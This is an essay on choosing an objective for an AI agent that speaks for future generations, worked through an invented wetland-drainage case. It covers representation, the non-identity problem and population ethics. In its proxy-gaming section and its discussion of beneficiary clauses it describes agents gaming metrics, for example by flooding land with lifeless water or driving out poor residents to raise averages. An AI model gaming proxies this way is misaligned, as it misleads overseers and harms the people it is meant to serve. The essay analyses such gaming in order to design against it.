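# Choosing an Objective for an AI Agent That Protects Future People's Interests

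## What the agent is asked to do, and a case to test it on

Decisions about land, debt, energy and the climate bind people who had no part in making them, including some who are not yet born. Political philosophers call this the problem of representing future generations, which means giving the people who will live after a decision some standing in it while it is still open. A few countries have set up bodies to do this. Since 1993, Finland's parliament has had a seventeen-member Committee for the Future, which reports on the long-term effects of policy but drafts no laws. Israel had a parliamentary commission that gave opinions on bills from 2001 to 2006. Nobody then appointed a new commissioner, and in 2010 the parliament abolished the commission, complaining of its cost and its power to interfere. *Political Representation of Future Generations* (Zwarthoed, 2018) surveys these experiments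 and the many that scholars have only proposed. More recently, the European Commission gained a commissioner for intergenerational fairness, and the UN Secretary-General proposed a special envoy for future generations, according to *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2025).

These offices exist to correct the bias of democratic laws towards present generations over future ones, which Dennis Thompson calls presentism in *Representing Future Generations* (2010). Voters prefer near benefits to distant ones, and politicians with a few years in office want results before they leave.

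A newer idea is to hand part of the work to an AI agent, an AI system that takes or recommends actions over time to pursue an objective. The objective is the rule or quantity the agent uses to rank its available actions. Future people, to whom the objective matters most, cannot help write it.

### The jobs an agent could do

*Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?* (Scheuermann and Aristidou, 2024) proposes that AI systems give a voice to nature and later generations, and it sorts their possible roles by two kinds of right. A voice right lets the system offer analysis and opinions. A decision right lets it take part in the decision, for instance by voting. A system with neither right only organizes the meeting, perhaps by reserving time on the agenda for the concerns of people who are absent. A system with only a voice right advises. A system with only a decision right might divide a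 conservation budget by fixed ecological measures without arguing for any project. A system with both sits on a board much as a human member does. Scheuermann and Aristidou warn that granting any decision rights raises hard questions about who is then morally and legally responsible.

Their scheme has no separate place for blocking or bargaining, though both appear in proposals for human representatives. Zwarthoed describes a plan by the philosopher Kristian Ekeli to reserve about 5% of a legislature's seats for representatives of the future, who could delay a harmful law for two years or until the next election. Other writers want an international guardian who would advise the parties to disputes that affect later generations. Christopher Stone, a legal scholar, considers giving such a guardian a stronger bargaining power, the ability to waive future people's rights when circumstances require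 it.

Some jobs require much more from the agent's objective than others. An adviser can work from a list of likely effects, while a voter needs a ranking of the proposed plans. An agent with a veto needs only a threshold. It blocks any plan below the threshold and doesn't have to compare the rest. A negotiator needs the most, because it must know how much of one good to give up for how much of another. An objective that only ranks plans doesn't provide that information.

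As Zwarthoed explains, ordinary constituents choose their representative, tell him what they want and watch what he does. Unborn people can do none of this. Ordinary representation can survive a vague mandate because constituents can correct their representative later through letters, polls and elections. Unborn people can't correct an agent that represents them, so its objective must come first. Zwarthoed borrows a remedy from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who distinguishes controlling representatives through sanctions from selecting them very carefully, as people do with judges and nannies. Only careful selection is possible here, and living people have to do it. For an AI agent, that largely means choosing the objective and checking before release that the agent really pursues it.

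The economist Oliver Hauser (2025), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that AI agents have no principles of fairness unless someone supplies them. Designers build them to maximize some function, which by default is usually the agent's own payoff. This describes agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward better than it describes language models, which absorb attitudes from their training text. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) found that language models rely more on their default biases when they weigh people's short- and long-term interests, so leaving an agent without a stated objective does not make it neutral.

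A sceptic will answer that all this only moves the problem back a step. Zwarthoed reports this objection as the "Münchhausen problem of motivation": living people who care too little about posterity will choose bad representatives for it, and posterity needs no representatives if they care enough. She answers that having a representative changes how citizens and lawmakers frame a question, so concern can grow where it was weak. For AI agents, writing the objective early also helps, because people who fix a rule before they know which marsh or pension fund it will affect have less to gain by bending it. This only partly answers the objection, since a town that already wants to drain its marsh will know which objective suits it.

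### Delegates and trustees

A delegate carries out the stated wishes of the people she serves, while a trustee uses her own judgment of what is good for them. Theorists have long argued over which of the two a member of parliament should be, but future people have stated no wishes, so a delegate would have nothing to carry out.

The task differs from most current work on AI representatives, in which each agent acts for a living person who can object if it misstates her views. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform where an agent interviews its user, then deliberates with other agents while the user is away. The user can inspect and correct the result at any time. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) lists related proposals, including AI proxies that would vote on behalf of shareholders and "agent advocates" controlled by individual users.

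An agent that predicts what later people would ask for and then follows the prediction is still a trustee rather than a delegate, because the prediction is its own judgment and the people it concerns cannot correct it. Such an agent is worse than one openly designed as a trustee, because its designers may feel no need to defend the judgments inside the forecast. Zwarthoed likewise argues that human representatives should act as trustees, since they cannot take instructions from later people, although they may have some clues to what those people will need.

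Thompson makes present people trustees of the democratic process, rather than of future people's welfare, which is the usual answer. He thinks the usual answer claims too much, for two reasons. Nobody can say with confidence what people a century from now will want across the whole range of their lives. And a trustee for particular future individuals runs into the non-identity problem, which is that a choice that changes who is born seems to leave no later person worse off than she would have been. In the modest version of his principle, each generation should leave its successors at least as much capacity to make collective decisions as it has itself. In the demanding version, it should increase their control over their own affairs up to the point where its own control begins to shrink.

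Thompson also sketches powers for such trustees, and calls them speculative. The trustees could temporarily halt a law that would seriously impair the democratic process in the future, and an independent court would review the challenge. They could also require governments to publish "posterity impact statements" that justify any harm to the democratic capacities of later citizens. Because the unborn cannot hold the trustees to account, the written requirements of the office would have to serve as the check on them. An AI agent's objective has a very similar role.

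This is a persuasive account of the office, but it is too narrow as an objective. Draining a wetland doesn't change elections, courts or parliaments, so a trustee of the democratic process would usually take no position on it. Thompson's argument allows a broader objective, because he grants that even people in the remote future will not want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease. An agent that has to take a position on land or savings needs that broader objective, but each extension brings back some of the guesswork he was trying to avoid.

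### What people have proposed and tried

Hauser's review is the most direct treatment of AI in decisions between generations. He calls such a decision an intergenerational dilemma. Present people can give something up to benefit later people, who can never return the benefit, and usually a great many must contribute before the sacrifice does any good. An AI agent can enter the dilemma as a participant under existing rules, or it can design the rules under which people deal with one another.

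The evidence for using agents as participants is modest. Hauser cites an experiment by Crandall and colleagues that compared 25 algorithms in repeated economic games and found only a few that cooperated well across tasks. The best of them worked well with other machines but cooperated well with people only when the players could exchange messages. In the studies he reviews, adding AI players never raised cooperation much above what people manage by themselves.

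Agents that write the rules have done better. Koster and colleagues trained one on records of people sharing a common resource, had it search for ways to redistribute the gains, and tested its scheme on new human players. The scheme sustained the resource better than the standard ones did. One of the agent's policies was new. It shared the gains in proportion to contributions when the resource was small, and equally when it was large. However, all the players belonged to one generation. Hauser doubts that the method carries over easily to dilemmas between generations, because cooperation in such games depends largely on the prospect of being repaid. When he wrote, he found no line of research on people and AI in intergenerational dilemmas.

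Simulations with language models are more relevant in one respect, because they show whether an agent looks ahead at all. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reviews GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource. The others failed mostly because they did not reason about the long-term effects of their actions. In related work by Willis and colleagues, agents that explicitly considered future consequences did better than short-sighted ones. However, these agents were protecting their own later rounds, which an agent can do well without caring about anyone else's future.

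Trials in which an AI speaks for absent people are rarer. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tested a tool at a three-day assembly of 19 students on making their campus sustainable. It transcribed the discussion, invented three people whom the decisions might affect, and wrote what each would find missing. These personas were typically owners of small local businesses or university maintenance staff. Delegates liked that the tool prompted discussion of neglected views but found its draft questions too general. One feared it would become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices." Unborn people could not attend an assembly anyway, but they also could not correct a persona that misrepresented them.

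The closest thing to a trial with future people took place in May 2026, when the EU Policy Lab, a unit of the European Commission, ran a workshop with four AI personas of young citizens of 2040. *Many futures, many voices* (2026) reports that participants found it hard to design policy for people whose values are largely unknown. They also found some of the personas' answers too specific, and had their richest discussions over silent props, such as the contents of a backpack. The personas did not advise anyone or make decisions. They also represented young people in 2040, and anyone over fourteen by then was already alive at the time of the workshop.

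Some institutions give AI systems formal posts. Basis Point Insight's *Can a Machine Fulfil a Director's Fiduciary Duty* mentions Diella, which Albania appointed as a minister in September 2025, and MAIA, which the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala placed on its investment committee in early 2026. It describes neither as serving future people. Some companies have created board seats for interests that can't speak for themselves, but people hold those seats. The French firm Norsys has given nature's representative a vote, according to IÉSEG's *Nature in the boardroom*, and the interiors brand House of Hackney appointed a lawyer to speak for nature and future generations, as Keating reports in *'What would nature say?'*. A short search in English in October 2026 found no AI agent with a seat, vote or veto on behalf of unborn people, but it could easily have missed one.

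Hauser ends by cautioning that computation uses energy, and that if heavy use of AI on behalf of later generations fails to find solutions, those generations will still bear the consequences. An agent of this kind should therefore count its own energy use among the drawbacks of its plans.

### Objectives, proxies and gaming

What people want for later generations is hard to put into a form that a machine can score, so designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Proxy gaming occurs when an agent raises the proxy without improving what the proxy stands for, or while damaging it.

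Proxies can be gamed in human politics too. Under Ekeli's plan, every citizen would cast two votes, one for an ordinary representative and one for a candidate from a party devoted to the future. Membership of such a party is a proxy for caring about future people. Zwarthoed points out that ordinary parties could found sham parties of the future to win extra seats. Ekeli would forbid this and have the courts enforce the ban, which gives judges the final say on who may represent future people. Repairs to a proxy often bring back someone's discretion in this way.

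For an AI agent, the trouble begins before it does anything like cheating. Let *V* be the true value of a plan to later people, *M* the measured score, and *E* the error, so that *M = V + E*. The agent compares many plans and picks the one with the highest *M*. A plan can score high because *V* is high or because *E* is. So even if the errors average out to zero over all the plans, the winning plan's score will tend to overstate its true value, and this tendency usually grows with the number of plans compared.

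Gaming in the strict sense starts when the agent's actions can change *E* itself. Suppose the agent must protect a marsh for later people, and its score is the number of hectares that a satellite classifies as wet. It can get the maximum score with shallow water in which nothing lives. Living clients would soon notice and complain, but if the clients are unborn, nobody will complain until a generation later, if anyone is able to by then.

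Five candidate objectives recur in the literature on obligations to future people:

- Projected welfare: forecast people's well-being over time, add it up under a stated weighting, and choose the plan with the largest total.
- Preservation of options: favour plans that leave later people able to choose for themselves, by putting off what cannot be undone or by keeping many goals within their reach.
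- Weak sustainability: do not let total wealth fall, where wealth is the summed value of produced, human and natural capital and one kind may replace another.
- Strong sustainability: keep up certain natural stocks, whatever the gains elsewhere.
- Just savings: pass on a fair amount, enough for later people to establish and keep just institutions, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed.

### The wetland

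A regional council must decide what to do with a 100-hectare wetland, and it has an agent to speak for the people who will live in the region later. The region and all the numbers are invented. The case has three generations of equal size. Generation 1 is alive and makes the decision, and generations 2 and 3 are future people. Draining the wetland is irreversible.

The council is considering three plans. The last row of the table shows what happens if the council keeps the wetland but generation 2 drains it.

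| Plan | Income, generation 1 | Income, generation 2 | Income, generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Drain and invest | 100 | 130 | 160 |
| Drain and spend | 160 | 90 | 80 |
| Keep now, generation 2 drains | 100 | 100 | 130 |

Welfare is the natural logarithm of income, so equal proportional gains add equal amounts of welfare. A rise from 50 to 100 adds about 0.69, as does a rise from 100 to 200. An extra unit of income adds more welfare for a poor generation than for a rich one.

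Nobody in generation 1 knows whether later generations will care about the wetland. There is a 50% chance that generations 2 and 3 will both value it as much as 100 of extra income, so that a generation with the wetland and an income of 100 is as well off as it would be with an income of 200 and no wetland. Otherwise, neither will value it at all.

In the region's accounts, produced capital such as roads, buildings and machines is worth 300, and draining the wetland yields 60. Under "drain and spend", generation 1 consumes the 60, bringing its income to 160. The accountants price the wetland at 50 based on what present residents would pay for it, so the price leaves out whatever generations 2 and 3 come to want.

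## Deciding whom the agent serves when its choices change who is born

"Drain and spend" looks like the plan that an agent for future people should oppose first, because it enriches generation 1 and leaves generations 2 and 3 with incomes of 90 and 80 instead of 100. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that complaints that such plans make later people worse off are mostly false. If he is right, the most natural wording for the agent's objective, "protect the interests of the people who will live here", would rule out almost no plans.

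### Why the plan seems to harm no one

The argument starts from a fact about conception. Each person grew from one egg and one sperm cell. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, claims that parents who had conceived more than a month earlier or later would in fact have had a different child. He needs no theory of what makes someone the same person, because philosophers who disagree about that can still agree on what would have happened. Applied to the wetland, the argument runs like this:

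1. Draining the wetland and spending the proceeds changes the details of life in the region, including who takes which job, who meets whom and when couples have children.
2. Children conceived more than a month earlier or later are different people. So the share of newborns who owe their existence to the drainage keeps growing, which Parfit compares to ripples in a pool. He thinks it plausible that after one or two centuries a community would contain nobody who would have been born whichever policy it had chosen.
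3. Suppose, for simplicity, that this already holds for everyone in generation 3. If the council had kept the wetland, none of them would ever have lived.
4. On an income of 80, their lives are worth living.
5. A life worth living is not worse for the person who lives it than never existing.
6. So "drain and spend" makes no member of generation 3 worse off than she would otherwise have been.
7. If a choice can be bad only by being bad for someone, nobody can object to the plan on generation 3's behalf.

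Since generation 1 gains, a plan that looks selfish now seems to benefit some people at nobody's expense.

The Erasmus student exchange was not designed as a population policy, but it may have changed who was born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission estimate that the program may have led to more than a million babies. Most of them would very likely not exist if neither parent had taken part.

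Parfit's example is a community that uses up certain resources, which makes its quality of life slightly higher for two centuries and then much lower for many centuries. He thought this large drop must give some reason against the policy, so he rejected the premise that what is bad must be bad for someone. Some philosophers would rather keep that premise, called the person-affecting view, and accept what follows from it.

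The non-identity problem also affects those who represent future people. Zwarthoed points out that whichever policy these representatives vote for, they speak for the people who result from it. An agent told to serve "the people who will live here" could therefore approve "drain and spend", and the people born afterwards would have no reason to wish it had done otherwise. Zwarthoed leaves this difficulty to others. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* quotes Parfit's 1983 remark that he would be "tempted to suppress the argument" because he did not want people to care less about the remote effects of their policies. Someone drafting an AI agent's objective cannot rely on suppressing it, since an agent trained on philosophical writing may well produce the argument itself.

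### How far people already alive can help

Some choices harm future people who would have existed anyway. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit describes a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks and kills or injures thousands. His laziness did not affect when anyone was conceived, so the same people would have lived, and escaped the disaster, if he had done his job. An agent that skips an inspection of the drained wetland's flood defences could harm unborn people in the same way.

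The number of people who would exist whichever of two plans is chosen depends on the plans compared. *Climate change, intergenerational justice, and the non-identity effect* reaches this conclusion about climate policy, and finds that limiting warming to 1.5°C has a highly significant effect on who is born when the alternative is no further mitigation. Draining 100 hectares is a much smaller change, and generation 3 would begin to be born well within a century, so some of its members would probably exist whatever the council did. Suppose that is true of 30 in every 100. Under "drain and spend", those 30 each lose 20 of income, and even a strict person-affecting view counts their total loss of 600. Comparing the two versions of generation 3 without regard to who is in them gives a loss of 2,000.

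People already alive can also be harmed. A girl who is five at the time of the vote may live another eighty years, mostly alongside people born after it, and anything that makes the region poorer or more dangerous in that time can make her worse off than she would otherwise have been. This is a good argument against plans whose damage arrives within a lifetime, but a weak one against "drain and spend", because the living get the extra 60. She has a complaint only if her share of that spending is smaller than what she loses later, and the largest loss falls on generation 3, when she will be old or dead.

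Resting the agent's case on overlap also creates a technical problem. *Impure Non-Identity Problem* (Tomlin, 2022) examines cases in which each single act makes someone worse off, although the acts together make nobody worse off. Drainage could be such a case. If the council drains one hectare at a time, each step barely changes who is born, so nearly everyone affected would have existed anyway and is slightly worse off. Together, the steps might replace the entire later population. An agent that looks only for people made worse off would then object to each step but approve the whole, so whoever drafts the proposal could determine the agent's answer by splitting or combining the steps.

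### Judging outcomes instead of comparing persons

Parfit's reply is to drop the comparison between one person's two possible lives. His Same Number Quality Claim, which he labels Q, is that if the same number of people would ever live in either of two outcomes, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived, even if they are different people. In the wetland case the generations are equal in size, so under Q a generation 3 living on 80 is worse than a different generation 3 living on 100. That restores the complaint against "drain and spend", but Q gives no way to weigh generation 3's loss against the 60 that generation 1 gains. The objectives in later sections do that weighing.

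Parfit tests whether identity should matter at all by imagining two medical programmes, only one of which the government can fund. A disability affects 2,000 newborns a year, and either programme would halve that number. The first treats pregnant women and so cures children who will be born anyway. The second warns women to wait two months before conceiving, so that 1,000 different children are born without the disability. If the government cancels the first programme, some people will have a disability that it could have cured. Cancelling the second harms no one in this way, because the disabled children born as a result would otherwise never have existed. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile, and calls this the No-Difference View. He reports that some people he knew disagreed, but more agreed.

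This view suits an agent well because the agent can work with forecasts of how people will live without determining who they would have been. But it has an uncomfortable consequence. Parfit recalls a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been fourteen when he was born, and his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. He asked whether the politician thought it would have been better if he had never been born. Parfit accepts that the politician's view implies this, but adds that it does not make the man's existence bad or give his mother reason to regret having him. An agent working under Q would have to say something similar to the people of a drained region.

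Some philosophers prefer mixed views, which give extra weight to people who will exist in any case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* objects that their proponents have not said how to balance the two kinds of reason these views combine. Philosophers can leave that question open while they work on it, but an agent needs the weight before it can rank plans.

### Counting a fall below a threshold as harm

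Other philosophers keep the idea that someone must be harmed but change the definition of harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a threshold account, on which a decision maker harms someone by bringing her into existence below a certain level of well-being or by pushing her below it once she exists. This counts as harm only if she would not have been in that state had the decision maker not acted at all. If some harm of this kind is unavoidable, the decision maker must also have failed to minimize it. The account doesn't require comparing her life with an alternative one, because the complaint is that she is worse off than she ought to be.

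With the threshold at an income of 85, "drain and spend" harms generation 3, which gets 80, but not generation 2, which gets 90. With the threshold at 75, it harms nobody. The verdict depends on the threshold, which the account does not specify, and a council that wants to drain will prefer a threshold of 75.

A threshold also misses losses above it. In the encyclopedia's example, a thief steals a new convertible from a very rich man, who stays far above any plausible threshold but has obviously lost something. In the wetland case, every generation stays above 85 under both "keep" and "drain and invest", so that threshold cannot rank the two. The usual fix is a disjunctive definition, which counts a person as harmed if she is below the threshold or is worse off than she herself would have been. This definition counts the rich man as harmed, but it still can't rank "keep" against "drain and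 invest" on behalf of people who exist only because one of them was chosen. It would be enough for an agent that can only veto, but not for one that votes or negotiates.

A deeper objection, which also applies to claims that future people have rights to a decent start, is that a person who is glad to be alive might waive the right, as the man who wrote to *The Times* seemed ready to do. David Velleman answers that being glad to have been born does not waive a birthright. James Woodward answers that people can be wronged without ending up worse off. In his example, a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a seat because of his race, and the plane then crashes. The refusal leaves Smith better off, but the ticket agent still wronged him. This argument is persuasive for insults and discrimination, but it is harder to extend to an income of 80, where the alleged wrong is only the low income and the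 person could not have existed without it.

Melinda Roberts defends the ordinary idea of harm differently, by looking at the odds before the choice. When the council votes, any particular person has a minute chance of being born into generation 3, and that chance is roughly the same whether the council drains the wetland or keeps it. Her life would be better if the council keeps the wetland, so keeping it gives her higher expected welfare, and draining it is a bad gamble for her. Critics dispute this reasoning, and much depends on whether harm is a matter of her prospects beforehand or of what would actually have happened to her. The view has a practical advantage for an agent, which will have only prospects to go on when it decides.

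### Serving whoever lives then

The simplest reply is to define the beneficiaries by a description rather than as particular individuals. The best-known defence comes from the philosopher Caspar Hare. *Solving the Non-Identity Problem* (Boonin 2019) sets out his argument in order to reject it. In Hare's example, Tess writes safety rules for cars. Her new rules make injuries milder, but they also change how people drive and therefore who crashes. Under the rules, Jill suffers a minor injury. Without them, she would have had no accident, and Jack would have been hurt more badly. Tess has made things worse for Jill but better for "accident victims", and most people would say that she did her job. Hare argues that a parent has the same kind of duty to "her child", whichever child that turns out to be.

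*David Boonin on the Non-Identity Argument* (Gardner, 2019) describes a case in which Wilma can take harmless pills for two months and then conceive a sighted child, Rocks. She doesn't bother, and instead conceives a blind child, Pebbles, whose life is worth living.

Boonin replies that Tess has her duty because she accepted it when she took the job, whereas Wilma accepted no such duty. This may well defeat Hare's argument about parents, but it helps in the case of an appointed trustee, since the council can assign the agent exactly such a duty. The agent's consent hardly matters here, because the council takes on the obligation and can specify to whom it is owed.

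Boonin also argues that Tess's duty is only to reduce the harm that accident victims suffer. If she had to make accident victims as well off as possible, she ought to steer crashes towards healthy people, who might still be better off afterwards than frail people with milder injuries. Similarly, a doctor could improve the health of "my patients" by accepting only healthy ones. Parfit has a comparable joke about a general who is always on the winning side because he changes sides whenever he is about to lose.

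These examples show a danger in the wetland case. An agent that must raise the average income of "whoever lives in the region" could support a plan that drives poor families out, which would raise the average without making anyone richer. But if the agent must only avoid harming whoever lives there, the original argument applies again, because "drain and spend" harms no one in the comparative sense. The mandate therefore has to require good lives for later residents and stop the agent from improving the figures by changing who counts as a resident.

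Contractualists, who ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, have a related proposal. Rahul Kumar bases the duty on the reasons that people in a given position typically have, such as not wanting a seriously compromised life, so the duty attaches to the position before anyone occupies it. The difficulty returns when a person would not have existed without the risk she would object to. David Wasserman bases the duty on the decision maker's role, and asks whether a parent or policymaker showed the concern that the role demands. That test is sensible for a council but less useful for an AI agent, because people can check an agent's recommendations much more easily than its concern.

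Parfit thought that words like "her child" hide the problem, because they seem to appeal to one person's interests when they don't refer to any one person. He has a point. A mandate can require the agent to serve whoever lives in the region, but the best reason for the council to adopt it is probably Q or something close to it.

### Accepting the conclusion

Boonin accepts the argument as sound. *Why Wear Blinders?* (2019) summarizes what he calls the Implausible Conclusion, that choices that seem to burden future people are permissible if those people would not otherwise have existed and nobody else is harmed. He attributes the widespread resistance to habit. A low quality of life nearly always means that somebody was made worse off, and people carry their reaction over to the unusual cases where nobody was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on non-identity objects that philosophers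 who have clearly understood this distinction since Parfit still think the community was wrong to use up its resources.

Few councils would appoint an agent for future people on Boonin's terms, since it would often have no objection to raise. His position is still a useful check on the objective. Even Boonin would accept arguments against a plan that concern living people or people who would be born in any case, and these are stronger than arguments that need a contested moral premise. An agent should report the two kinds separately, so that the council can see how much of the case against draining depends on that premise.

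### When the plans lead to different numbers of people

Q applies only when the same number of people would live in each outcome. If the numbers differ, we need a rule for comparing a smaller population of better lives with a larger population of worse ones. Parfit called this missing rule Theory X and never claimed to have found it. It would have to compare, for example, 10 people at welfare 8 with 20 people at welfare 5, where welfare 0 marks a life that is only just not worth living.

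| Rule | 10 people at welfare 8 | 20 people at welfare 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 80 | 100 |
| Average welfare | 8 | 5 |
| Total welfare above a critical level of 4 | 40 | 20 |

Given the same facts, the total rule favours the larger population and the other two rules favour the smaller one. Each rule gives bad answers in some cases.

Under the total rule, 1,000 people at welfare 0.1 also score 100 and beat the 10 people at 8. With enough people, lives barely worth living outweigh any number of excellent ones. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. The average rule avoids this, but makes it wrong to add an eleventh person at welfare 7 to the 10 at 8, because the average falls to about 7.9. It also counts adding 10 people at −9 to 10 people at −10 as an improvement.

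The critical-level rule subtracts a fixed amount, here 4, from each person's welfare. Large populations of very poor lives then lose their advantage, although 401 people at 4.1 still score slightly higher than the 10 at 8. But lives between 0 and 4 count as negative even though they are worth living. A hundred extra people at welfare 3 score −100, while ten extra people at −5 score −90, so the rule ranks creating the ten miserable lives as better. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this the sadistic conclusion.

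In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer tries a person-affecting approach. On his view, the suffering in a life gives us a reason that can require us not to create it, while the happiness in it gives us only a reason that permits creating it. This lets people have children without obliging them to, and Pummer argues that it can still require us to choose better lives for future people over worse ones. The view would be awkward for an agent to apply, because a permission doesn't translate into a score.

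Some philosophers now think that the repugnant conclusion is not so repugnant, or that nearly every credible theory implies some version of it. So a drafter cannot expect to find the right rule by eliminating all the others.

The choice has practical effects even in a small region. Suppose draining the wetland makes room for houses, so that generation 3 is larger. On the case's logarithmic scale, 100 people with an income of 100 have a total welfare of 460.5. It takes only 106 people with an income of 80 to exceed that, with 464.5. But this scale puts zero welfare at an income of 1 only because the logarithm of 1 is zero. If a life stops being worth living at an income of 50, the scale should be the logarithm of income divided by 50, and it then takes 148 people with an income of 80 to exceed the total welfare of the 100 richer people. Moving the zero can change a ranking only when the population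 size varies, and setting it is mathematically the same as choosing a critical level.

### The clauses to settle

The beneficiary clause should cover everyone born after the vote who lives in the region, with the same weight whether or not they would have been born under another plan. It should also cover anyone a plan drives out, and their later children, so that the agent gains nothing by moving poor people across the boundary. Whether to include today's children is harder to decide. Including them strengthens objections to damage in the next few decades, but they also share in generation 1's 160, and counting that gain could lead an agent meant to protect future people to recommend "drain and spend". It seems better to leave today's children's interests to the council and their parents, and let the agent cite their losses as evidence.

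The time span needs an explicit end, because everyone after the cut-off gets no weight. If the span ended with generation 2, the agent would count the incomes of 90 but not the later incomes of 80. A drained wetland also stays drained, so there is a case for extending the span for as long as the agent can forecast any difference between the plans. Uncertainty alone does not justify a short span. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intergenerational justice notes that some predictions, such as that a resource will have run out, become safer the further ahead one looks.

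The most defensible default for the population rule is to compare plans as though each would lead to the same number of people. Parfit allows this when nobody can predict how a choice will affect the number of people, which he thinks is true in most cases. Where a plan would predictably change the population, as new housing on the drained land might, the agent should show the council the results under the total, average and critical-level rules, state the zero point used, and make no recommendation that depends on choosing between the rules. An agent with a vote can't leave that choice to the council, so its drafters have to pick one rule before the vote and publish the bad conclusions that follow from it.

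## Deciding what to assume about the wants of future people

Once the mandate covers whoever lives in the region after the vote, the agent has to judge how well those people could live under each plan, which depends partly on what they want. The wetland case assumes a 50% chance that later generations will care about the wetland, but a real council would have to find such a figure or decide without one. Witsenhausen (1974), in *On the Uncertainty of Future Preferences*, warned that long-range planners often overlook how likely later preferences are to conflict with the preferences they started from.

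### Why later wants are uncertain

Tastes can change by chance. Birdwatching might be a common hobby in eighty years or a forgotten one, and what the council does about the wetland may have no effect on which. An agent can treat this like uncertainty about the weather and put a probability on each outcome.

Tastes also depend on what earlier people leave behind. Children who grow up beside a wetland may come to love it, but they would have no occasion to if it had been drained. Suppose the chance that generation 3 cares about the wetland is 50% if the council keeps it and 10% if the council drains it. The agent's forecast of tastes then depends on the plan it is evaluating, so it has no single set of wants by which to judge both plans. But Ayong Le Kama and Schubert, two economists whose model comes up below, remark that irreversible damage to the environment could make people care about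 it more.

Finally, people may adapt to a loss and stop minding it. Philosophers call wants formed this way adaptive preferences, and the usual illustration is Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Someone who has coughed since childhood because the air is foul may think coughing is normal, and an agent that counted only complaints would conclude that the air did her no harm. But contentment isn't always suspect. Few people today miss travelling by horse, and we don't think they are deceiving themselves. We can show living people the alternative and ask them again, but for people not yet born, the agent would have to forecast both whether they will be content and why.

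### Writing the uncertainty into the objective

One method is to give the agent several welfare functions and a probability for each. Ayong Le Kama and Schubert (2004) do this in *Growth, Environment and Uncertain Future Preferences* for a planner whose economy uses up environmental quality, which renews itself at a steady rate. People gain welfare from consumption and from the environment, and φ is the weight they put on the environment. At some later date φ switches once, to a higher value with probability *p* or to a lower one with probability 1 − *p*.

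In the simplest version, the two sources of welfare add together and the switch has a fixed chance λ of happening each year. The planner should then act as though φ were an average of today's value, weighted by the discount rate ρ (the yearly rate at which later benefits lose weight), and the expected later value, weighted by λ. Each year the economy should consume a share ρ/(1 + average) of environmental quality. Suppose ρ and λ are both 2%, and φ is 1 today and will switch to 4 or 0 with equal probability. The expected later value is 2, so the average is 1.5 and the planner consumes 0.8% a year, instead of the 1% that would be best if tastes never changed.

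This result fits the intuition that uncertainty about later tastes favours conservation. *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation* (Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal, 1998) had reached a similar result for planners who expect tastes to become greener on average. Ayong Le Kama and Schubert show that the result depends on how the planner adds up welfare. If people value extra consumption more when their surroundings get worse, a planner with a healthy environment and good growth prospects may do best to consume heavily before the switch in tastes, as insurance against later deprivation. They suggest that this could explain the attitude of many developed countries to global warming. A designer who expects uncertainty to make the agent cautious should therefore check the welfare function first.

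An agent can also work without probabilities. Its designers list the tastes that future people might reasonably have, and the agent prefers one plan to another only if the first plan is at least as good under every listed taste and better under at least one. The table gives generation 3's income under each plan, adjusted for what the wetland is worth to that generation. The last row adds a taste that the original case left out.

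| Generation 3's attitude to the wetland | Keep | Drain and invest | Drain and spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values it as much as 100 of income | 200 | 160 | 80 |
| Indifferent | 100 | 160 | 80 |
| Would give up 30 of income to be rid of its mosquitoes | 70 | 160 | 80 |

With only the top two tastes on the list, the agent ranks "keep" above "drain and spend" but cannot rank "keep" against "drain and invest". If the list also includes the mosquito-haters' taste, the agent can no longer rank "keep" above "drain and spend", although it still ranks "drain and invest" above "drain and spend". A longer list makes the agent less useful because it can rank fewer options. Whoever draws up the list therefore has a good deal of control over when the agent can make a recommendation.

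The remaining method is to ignore tastes and track things that most lives require, such as clean water, food, protection from disease and a basic education. Rawls's primary goods, part of the same theory as his account of just savings, are a similar idea. This method handles adaptation well, because it counts the woman with the cough as badly off whatever she thinks of her health. It does much worse with things people value but don't need, which for some of generation 3 may include the wetland.

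### Whether anyone knows enough

A sceptic can use all this to argue against having such an agent at all. Representing people means advancing their interests, and nobody knows the interests of people a century away, so an agent that claims to speak for them speaks only for its designers.

The usual reply is that future people will share our basic needs. Their bodies will be much like ours, so they will need drinkable water however they spend their free time. Thompson's concession about toxic chemicals and chronic disease rests on the same point. We therefore know enough to oppose poisoning a water supply, but this does not help us choose between "keep" and "drain and invest", since every generation has an income of at least 100 under both. Lists of needs also go out of date; one written in 1850, for example, would not have included electricity.

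### A limit on the chance of regret

Krysiak and Krysiak (2006), in *Sustainability with Uncertain Future Preferences*, do not rely even on shared needs. They argue that comparing the welfare of people who live centuries apart assumes that all generations share a basic concept of well-being, which they don't think anyone can take for granted. They look instead for a minimal duty to later people that requires no such comparison.

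In their model, each generation inherits a stock of produced capital *K* and a stock of nature *N*. Each generation also has a type, a number that sets how much it cares about one stock relative to the other. Types range from generations that cannot do without nature to generations that place no value on it. Present people know only the probabilities of the types, and these can be more spread out for generations further in the future.

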